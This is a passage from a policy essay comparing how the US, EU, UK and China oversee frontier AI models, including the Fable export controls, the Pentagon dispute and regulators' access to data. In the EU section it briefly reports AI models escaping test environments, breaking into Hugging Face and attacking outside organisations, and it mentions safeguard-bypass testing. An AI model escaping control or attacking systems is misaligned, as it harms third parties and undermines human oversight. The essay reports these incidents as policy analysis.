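Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with other governments.

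Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and an attacker could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. But those risks don't justify hiding the procedure. The FDA keeps companies' trade secrets confidential while publishing what they must prove and how long a review should take.

The companies' other promises are public but not binding. In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It relies on internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes the approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the commitment's four main goals. The companies are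 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### The security case

The government had reason to be concerned in June. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable had the same abilities behind a filter, and Anthropic has said that no developer can make such a filter perfect.

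Eight models reproduced Amazon's result, but that does not completely resolve this concern. Officials may have worried less about those particular bugs than about whether the same trick, or a slightly better one, would unlock abilities the other models lacked. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos, but a government that had just heard of the problem could not have known that. A short suspension was one way to find out. It was also easy to reverse, because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody could have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

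The official who spoke to Axios said the government also wanted Fable kept offline until it had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the new system, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute, with a transparent procedure and technical evidence.

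### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk" label

People doubted the government's motives mainly because it was already trying to punish Anthropic over a separate dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in August. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

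Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

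Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work, and issued a formal designation on 3 March.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo's main claim was that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery and sabotage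 it. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only officials' distrust of a company that criticised them in the press.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the government's broader argument that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". Trust in a supplier does matter when the buyer cannot inspect the product, but that is true of every other AI company the Pentagon buys from.

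The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding by two votes to one Hegseth's use of the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk the law covers. In April the court had already refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the court was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

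On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. She objected to the wider measures, which reached other agencies and the private business of defence contractors. On her findings, those measures count as repurposing, because Congress meant the law to keep saboteurs out of military systems and officials used it to make an example of a critic. Replacing Claude inside the Pentagon is harder to classify, because a buyer may reasonably reject a supplier's terms.

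### Telling safety from retaliation

None of this proves why the Commerce Department acted in June. Lutnick ran Commerce, not the Pentagon, and Lin's case was about other decisions. The government was also working with Anthropic throughout, and some agencies wanted Mythos for their own use. But the same president oversaw both departments, so the earlier dispute is a reason to look closely at the evidence.

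The most useful document would be a technical assessment from before 5:21 pm on 12 June. If Commerce already had test results showing what Fable could do once someone got past its filter, and a threshold it would apply to any company, that would strongly support the safety explanation. A justification officials wrote afterwards, like the Pentagon's memo, would support the retaliation explanation. It would also help to know whether technical staff proposed the controls or political appointees ordered them.

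The demands officials made in the negotiations are another test of whether their motive was safety. Everything Anthropic has disclosed about the negotiations concerns jailbreaks, testing and cyber defence, which fits that motive. If officials had also asked it to accept the Pentagon's terms or withdraw its lawsuits, the safety explanation would fail. Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, so whether officials made such demands remains open. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes only a general reference to the department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of a technology reaching people who should not have it.

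Officials' treatment of other companies gives some evidence for a safety motive and some for retaliation. The restriction on GPT-5.6 suggests that they feared powerful cyber models whoever made them, but they left alone several models that could reproduce the exploit from the Amazon report. Suppose someone begins by thinking the two motives equally likely. If the GPT-5.6 restriction is three times as likely under a safety motive as under retaliation, the odds become 3 to 1 for safety. If leaving the other models alone is three times as likely under retaliation, the odds return to even. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who know all the public facts can still disagree.

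Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department removed a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly. But Anthropic is an interested party, and the centre may have formed its opinion only after the ban.

Both motives may have been present. An official who sincerely feared Fable might still have telephoned a friendlier company instead of sending it a directive on a Friday evening. On present evidence, the June controls are function creep under political direction, because the government used an export law to recall a product at home, but they are not yet a proven case of repurposing.

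### Heath's chokepoint argument

This system seems so far to have harmed the companies, but Heath argues that the largest may also gain from it. His Just Security essay, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, came out after the executive order and before the Fable controls. It borrows from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how powerful states control others' access to essential points in a network, such as payment systems. Heath thinks the second Trump administration governs at home by controlling similar points, where it can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without going through Congress or the courts.

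Early access to a frontier model could become such a point. A bank that gets a new model three months before its competitors can repair its software first, and a software company can build products on it first. Whoever decides which companies are "trusted partners" can therefore give them a valuable advantage, and officials can decide case by case because the order contains no criteria.

The leading developers also benefit, in Heath's account. They have invested billions of dollars and want protection from cheaper rivals. The order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group, so the established companies can help write rules that newcomers will find hard to meet. Government approval also makes the established companies look responsible. Heath notes that OpenAI published its own policy paper on the day of the order, and that an OpenAI executive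 said the company would push for mandatory evaluations. The law firm A&O Shearman soon advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status.

If Heath is right, capture and political use can occur together. In Stigler's theory, firms want barriers against competitors, while in McChesney's, politicians want something in return for favours. A system of secret and discretionary access can give both groups what they want. The FCC's waiver for Nexstar, after the company dropped Kimmel, may be an example.

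The events of June fit only half of the theory. The White House controlled access, but Anthropic lost its main product for over two weeks and OpenAI said publicly that it disliked its delay, so neither company seems to have bought protection. Later events fit the theory better. Anthropic began drafting an industry standard for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and six large companies now negotiate safety deadlines directly with the president's task force. To test the theory properly, researchers would need the list of trusted partners and the reasons for each choice, so they could see whether small developers, critics of the president and companies without lobbyists had been left out.

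The Center for American Progress describes worse scenarios: officials could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. No evidence of either has emerged, but because the framework is unpublished, it is hard to see how outsiders would find out.

### What became of CAISI

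The United States already had a civilian body for testing frontier models. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department, after an executive order in October 2023. The institute had no power to block a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their major new models before and after launch, and it tested some of them with its British counterpart.

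Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mandate. It would be the industry's main contact in the government, develop voluntary standards, and test models for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. It would also assess foreign models and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. A year later he cited national security when he took Fable off the market.

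CAISI still does technical work, including tests of Fable's safeguards, but Executive Order 14409 does not name it. NIST's director is among the officials consulted on the framework, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The government therefore kept its civilian experts as advisers and gave the formal decision to an agency that works in secret.

The practical reason is that the NSA knows far more about attacking and defending computers than NIST does, and some of the tests draw on classified knowledge. But the choice moves American AI oversight towards the security agencies. CAISI's position is weak, because a commerce secretary created it in its present form and another could close it or give it different work.

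### Proposed replacements

Most critics of the present system want the government to keep some power over dangerous models, but they disagree about who should hold it. Their proposals differ on who appoints the people in charge, who pays them, what they must publish and who can appeal.

One model for AI oversight is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join, and their fees fund it. A board of industry and public members runs it, and the president appoints none of them. FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions, but as a private company it does not have to answer freedom-of-information requests. A broker can appeal a penalty first within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal court.

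An AI version of FINRA could hire engineers quickly at market salaries, and a president could not fire its staff. But it would be more exposed to capture than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms, few of which can threaten its budget. If six AI developers shared the cost equally, each would provide about 17 per cent, enough for one angry member to threaten the budget. The president would also keep some influence. A private regulator needs a public agency above it, partly because courts have doubted that a private body can expel a company on its own authority. Since *Slaughter*, a president can probably remove the heads of such an agency at will.

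AI developers are due to hire auditors by the end of December under an accord that is not binding. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, much as Boeing employed the people who approved its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. FINRA's main weakness is a similar dependence on the firms it oversees, but the SEC supervises FINRA, and the auditors have no equivalent supervisor.

Sunstein's commission would be a federal agency. Because its members would make binding decisions, the Constitution would require the president to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them. Congress would normally fund the commission, so developers couldn't threaten its budget, but a hostile majority could cut it. The commission would have to publish its rules for comment, and a company could challenge a final decision in court. These are large advantages over an unpublished framework, but they come with the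 slowness that McGarity described. Only the president's own promise would protect a commissioner from being dismissed for refusing an improper request.

A proposal from the Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, a court could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. In the Fable case, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but Anthropic would have learned the reasons and could have asked a judge to examine them while the model was offline. The proposal deals mostly with appeals and doesn't specify who would do the testing.

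The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has her own framework. Her earlier work started from NIST, and in 2024 she and the Republican Todd Young sponsored a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, with voluntary standards and tests. The bill would have made the institute harder to close and provided funding from Congress. But the institute would have stayed inside the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Developers would have had little to appeal against, because the institute could not have stopped a release.

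Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats swept the November midterms, which improves the prospects for hearings on the Fable controls and the secret framework. But H.R. 9925 and every other unfinished bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any bill that limits the president's discretion will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

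## AI oversight in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The US government has vetted frontier models without a statute. The European Union has a long, detailed statute, Britain relies on companies' consent, and China added AI to a system it had already built to control the internet. Officials in all three places question models and judge their answers, but they work for very different institutions.

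### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose commissioners are political appointees. It enforces the AI Act of 2024 against companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model can pose such risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

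These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's online edition of the Act, the AI Office can first demand documents. If they are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either directly or through outside experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with sales of €100 million.

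A company can release a model without asking for permission first, so this is not approval regulation. The Commission cannot pressure a developer by delaying its application, as the FDA could with a drugmaker.

The European Commission's access can go further than the FDA's, though. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the company's own employees have. They can also make the company turn off any logging of their access. That stops the company from learning what they test, but it also removes an outside record of what they looked at, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own. The FBI's unlogged searches of Section 702 data are a reason to want such a record.

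In urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act covers, the regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This power comes closest to what the Commerce Department did to Fable. But the Commission would have to find an apparent breach of the Act and adopt a formal decision, and the Court of Justice of the EU can review every such decision, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and open its file on request. The Court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

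### What the Commission may do with what it learns

The Act's confidentiality rule (*Article 78*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows officials to request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must protect trade secrets and delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

These limits do not affect the exchange of information between authorities, or anyone's duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. The Commission can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. A company that sees the Commission's file may use the documents only for that case and related ones, but the July regulation does not explicitly place the same limit on the Commission. The written protections for American tax records are stricter, but ICE still obtained 47,000 addresses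 from them.

Most of the information the AI Office collects is about companies, so it would be of little use against a private citizen. Access to hosting infrastructure could be an exception, because users' conversations may pass through it or be stored there. EU data-protection law would still apply to those conversations, and nobody has reported officials asking for such access.

### From questions to possible investigations

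The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not say which companies had received them. A week later, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received them.

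In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, which is consistent with Benifei's complaint if the notice came after the blog post.

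On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also mentioned recalling models, the strongest measure in the Act, and that the Commission had not publicly raised recalls over a particular incident before. Although a threat made before any order may remind readers of Brendan Carr, Regnier's demand concerned break-ins at other organisations, which the Act's rules on cyber risk are meant to address.

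Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests about the two incidents after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Office asked further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

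The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has only sent the companies questions and is still assessing their replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. According to Stanciuc, the Commission thinks the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act does not apply, the EU cannot punish an accident in the laboratory, even though it can demand the weights of a model on sale.

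### Signs of capture and delay in Brussels

Companies can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about a thousand participants, but the model providers also had their own workshops with the lead drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The code was due in May of that year and came out in July. Meta refused to sign it, but the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

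The AI Office calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after August. Mätzler describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, an official says the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue", and the Digital SME Alliance, a lobby for small technology firms, calls Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in "silence".

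The conditions for capture are present, although none of this is enough to count as capture under the coding rule, and the providers know things that the drafters needed to learn. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

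That takes staff, and the unit with the new powers had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FAA office that failed to understand the 737 MAX had 47 people and oversaw one manufacturer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

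The European Commission both regulates and promotes the AI industry. Its special envoy for industrial AI works to get European companies to use the technology, and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser covers "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same two jobs for nuclear power.

The EU's slowness is clearest in its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act, citing "implementation challenges" raised in consultations. The resulting amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk rules by 16 months to 2 December 2027. They gave AI built into regulated products another year, until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Industry had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards companies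 were supposed to follow were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

The Omnibus was a partial retreat, since it left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged and added a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images. Fines may also take a long time. The July regulation gives the Commission five years to impose one, but each request for documents restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A breach that ended in September 2026 could lead to a fine as late as September 2036, or later if a court case intervenes. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft with similar terms for the AI systems of platform companies such as Google and Meta.

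### The UK AI Security Institute

No statute mentions Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it in November 2023 from a taskforce they had set up that spring with £100 million. It tests what companies agree to show it, but it cannot demand documents or block a model.

At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, leading AI developers backed government testing of their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Access improved later in 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart (now CAISI) published joint evaluations of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1.

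The institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and how easily someone can get past their safeguards. In December 2025 it reported finding weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute had obtained detailed evidence about a serious danger without any legal powers, and the companies had presumably used some of it.

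However, the institute depends on developers' goodwill. A company that disliked a report could delay access to its next model, and the institute would have no remedy. The institute gives developers its detailed findings and decides which findings to publish. It also recruits from the companies, and hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as its research director. These are reasons to watch for capture, although no one has shown that the institute softened a finding to please a developer.

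The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also form a joint team with the Home Office to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child abuse.

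The institute's ties to intelligence predate its current name. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, sat on the original taskforce's advisory board in 2023. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. The examples of the IRS and the Census Bureau suggest that the danger of such ties depends on what information the civil agency holds. The institute has test results and methods for defeating safeguards, but is not known to keep records of ordinary users' conversations. An intelligence agency could use those methods against foreign targets, or ask the institute to keep a flaw secret. GCHQ already has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for its own use. Using AI test results in that process would be function creep, but no such case is public.

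Outsiders would have trouble learning about any work the UK's AI Security Institute does with GCHQ. Britain's freedom-of-information law applies to the institute, but it exempts anything that came from GCHQ or relates to it. Companies have almost nothing to appeal against, because they can refuse a test they object to.

The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. That November Kyle said he would legislate to make the voluntary agreements binding and give the institute independence from ministers. The government had introduced no such bill by early December 2026. A statute would make the institute harder to ignore, and Parliament would decide for the first time what the institute is for. Ministers changed its name and priorities in 2025 without a vote, as Lutnick did with CAISI four months later.

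### China's Cyberspace Administration

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a government agency and a Communist Party office, and the same staff work for both. Xi Jinping chairs the Party commission above it. The CAC's main work is deciding what people may say and read online.

In July 2023 the CAC and six other bodies, including the police ministry, issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect that August. The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred and obscenity. A company that offers a chatbot able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service. Companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China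 are exempt.

The company applies to the CAC's provincial office with its own test results, and officials run further tests. A standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks. Eight of them come under the heading of socialist values, and none is a model escaping human control. The standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a random sample of them must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In a sample of 300 of each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first kind and no more than 15 of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system and history, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether also fails.

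Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The main tests require only a chat window, so inspectors do not need the model's weights. The measures also oblige companies to act against users who break the law with a chatbot and to report them. Users normally sign up with a telephone number, which Chinese law ties to their identity. In this respect the CAC resembles the security agencies more than the EU AI Office does.

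The CAC publishes the names of registered services, but not its test questions or its reasons for refusing applications. An employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt without a clear explanation, and that the process took months. A company can legally challenge a refusal in court or ask the CAC to reconsider, but it will need the same officials' approval for its next product, and the courts also answer to the Party.

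China's system isn't especially slow or hostile to business. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and roughly twice as many by late 2025. After companies objected, it also dropped some of the strictest demands in its 2023 draft, such as a guarantee that training data was true. The same rules led companies to build chatbots that refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

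### Why China stays out of the count

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) uses AI oversight to control political speech more thoroughly than any agency discussed in the previous sections. The law openly gave it the power for that purpose, so it is not repurposing that power.

The CAC belongs outside the count, because including it would mislead whether it was classed as a case of repurposing or as a clean record. Suppose a count of ten overseers found repurposing at two, a base rate of 20 per cent. Adding the CAC as a third case would raise the rate to 27 per cent, and people would take this as evidence that safety powers come to be used for political ends. Adding it as a clean record would lower the rate to 18 per cent, and AI oversight would look safer only because a censor had been counted.

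China is evidence of a separate danger, that lawmakers may write political control into an overseer's mandate. This can happen even if overseers are rarely repurposed, and readers can check for it by reading the law. The EU's list of systemic risks includes "harmful manipulation", which a future Commission could stretch to cover persuasive political speech, much as the FCC stretched "the public interest". In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. That order also has a stated political purpose, but it covers only government purchases.

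### How much the parent institution matters

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls speech, but it does not have the deepest technical access of the overseers. It tests models' political answers with questions that any user could type. The European Commission can demand a model's weights but has so far announced only requests for information. A bank of test questions about nerve agents works the same way as one about Tiananmen, with the same refusal thresholds, and people above the technical staff choose which to use.

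Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the parent institution from that of the political system around it. China has a Party office as its regulator and no independent courts, so we cannot tell which of the two matters more. The American case helps a little because the United States has independent courts, although none examined the Fable directive, since Anthropic chose to negotiate. CAISI and the British institute do similar tests inside civilian departments, but the US government gave the decision about covered models to the NSA.

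None of these bodies is formally independent, so formal independence does not explain the differences either. The Commission's restraint seems to come more from procedure. It must give a company its reasons when it requests access to a model, and a court it does not control can overturn its decisions. It also answers to a parliament that can dismiss it and works among 27 governments that rarely want the same thing. This arrangement makes the Commission difficult to use against one country's political opposition, but it also helps to make it slow.

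Technical powers still affect how much damage a bad government could do. If British ministers wanted to punish an AI company for its chatbot's politics, the institute could do little to help, because it cannot compel anyone. A Commission with the same aim could access the weights and impose large fines, and it could keep a model off the market before a court had heard the company.

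## How access to data, compute and model internals changes an overseer

A government that wants to misuse an overseer can use only the powers and information the overseer already has. Agencies differ widely in both. They also differ in how openly they work, how easily a court can correct them, and whether their leaders can refuse an order without losing their jobs.

| Body | Records on named people | Power to stop or delay | Standards | Secrecy | Appeal to courts | Leaders' job protection | Observed failure |
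|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | FBI files on scientists | Clearances, reactor licences | Vague on loyalty | High | Little over clearances | Yes | Repurposing |
| NRC | Few | Reactor licences | Mostly fixed | Low until 2025 | Yes | Until 2026 | Ossification, weak capture, political direction |
| FAA (certification) | Few | Aircraft certificates | Mostly fixed | Company secrets | Yes | No | Some capture |
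| FAA (airspace) | Few | Immediate closures | Vague | Reasons often unpublished | Yes, once a closure has begun | No | Repurposing |
| FDA | Few | Drug approvals | Fixed on evidence, loose on timing | Company secrets | Yes | No | Ossification, capture, function creep, repurposing |
| FCC | Few | Station licences, mergers | Vague | Low, but threats are informal | Yes, but hard to use against a threat | Doubtful since 2026 | Repurposing |
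| FBI | Very many | Searches, arrests | Vague until the 1970s | High | Only for people who find out | No | Repurposing, function creep |
| NSA (surveillance) | Very many | None | Vague | Very high | Only for people who find out | No | Function creep |
| Census Bureau | Almost everyone | None | Fixed, but suspended in 1942 | High | Little in wartime | No | Repurposing |
| IRS | Most adults | Audits, tax exemptions | Fixed, with elastic exceptions | High | Yes | No | Repurposing, partly blocked |
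| Commerce and NSA (model vetting) | None known | Export controls | Unpublished | High | Limited | No | Function creep, political direction |
| CAISI | None known | None | Voluntary | Partial | Nothing to appeal | No | None shown |
| EU AI Office | Few | Recalls, fines | Partly vague | Company secrets | Yes | Parliament can dismiss the Commission | Delay |
| UK AI Security Institute | None known | None | Its own | High where GCHQ is involved | Little to appeal | No | None shown |
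| CAC | Through companies | Chatbot registration | Vague values, fixed test scores | High | Mostly on paper | No | Political control written into law |

Job protection explains little of this record, since the AEC's commissioners had it and the FAA's administrators do not. Personal records and loosely defined powers explain more, because in every case of repurposing officials used either information about individuals or a power to stop something without meeting a fixed test. The FDA's delay of emergency contraception comes closest to being an exception. The agency had a fixed standard of evidence, but its leaders could put off applying it.

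An AI overseer's access matters because of what it lets the agency learn about people and what it lets the agency stop. Access to a frontier model adds a danger that older regulators never posed, because an agency that holds a copy of the model can use it to carry out tasks.

### Data about companies and data about people

Test results, safety plans and most incident reports describe a company and its product, so an official could leak them to hurt the company but could do little with them against a private citizen. An official could do more harm to private citizens with chatbot conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and politics. A searchable store of those conversations would reveal far more than the NSA's telephone records did.

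Evaluators do not need customers' conversations to judge a new model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out what an outside evaluator might ask a developer for, from a bare minimum to everything useful. Their fullest list includes a breakdown of the training data, direct access to the safety filters, complete internal test reports, and transcripts of testers trying to break the model's safeguards, but not customers' conversations. Training data can also contain personal information, but they suggest controlled queries that let an evaluator ask questions of the data set without taking it away.

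Misuse after release is harder to investigate without access to users' conversations. Suppose a company reports that somebody got past a chatbot's filter and obtained instructions for making a poison. A safety agency needs the prompt that worked and the model's answer to test other models for the same weakness. It does not need the user's name, which the police can ask a judge for a warrant to obtain if they need it. The safety agency therefore needs only an incident report without names or personal details.

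In aviation, for example, NASA has collected pilots' reports of their own mistakes on the FAA's behalf since 1976, and it removes the names before sharing the reports. NASA has no power over a pilot's licence, so pilots have less reason to hide the truth from it. But without the names, the FAA can't ask pilots follow-up questions.

An AI agency that relied on such reports would also depend on companies to decide what went into them, and a company may leave things out, as Boeing did with its slow simulator result. Inspectors could check the reports against a random sample of conversations. Suppose a company's monitors flag 10,000 conversations in a month and its staff dismiss them all as harmless, wrongly in 1 case out of 100. A sample of 400 would contain about four of the mistakes, with about a 2 per cent chance of containing none. Inspectors could read the sample at the company's offices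 and take away only the number of mistakes they found. They would still be reading strangers' conversations, and the company would still choose what its monitors flagged, but the government would hold no database of conversations for other agencies to search.

The law should also ban any other use of the material inspectors take away. Census and tax laws contained such bans, which did not always prevent other uses. A ban also has a drawback, since a consumer agency could not use incident reports to check a company's advertising. Deletion is more reliable than a ban because no later government can hand over a file that no longer exists. But it can destroy evidence that an inspector general would need to investigate the overseer, so the agency should keep a record of every request it makes, even after it deletes the answers.

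### Four levels of control over compute

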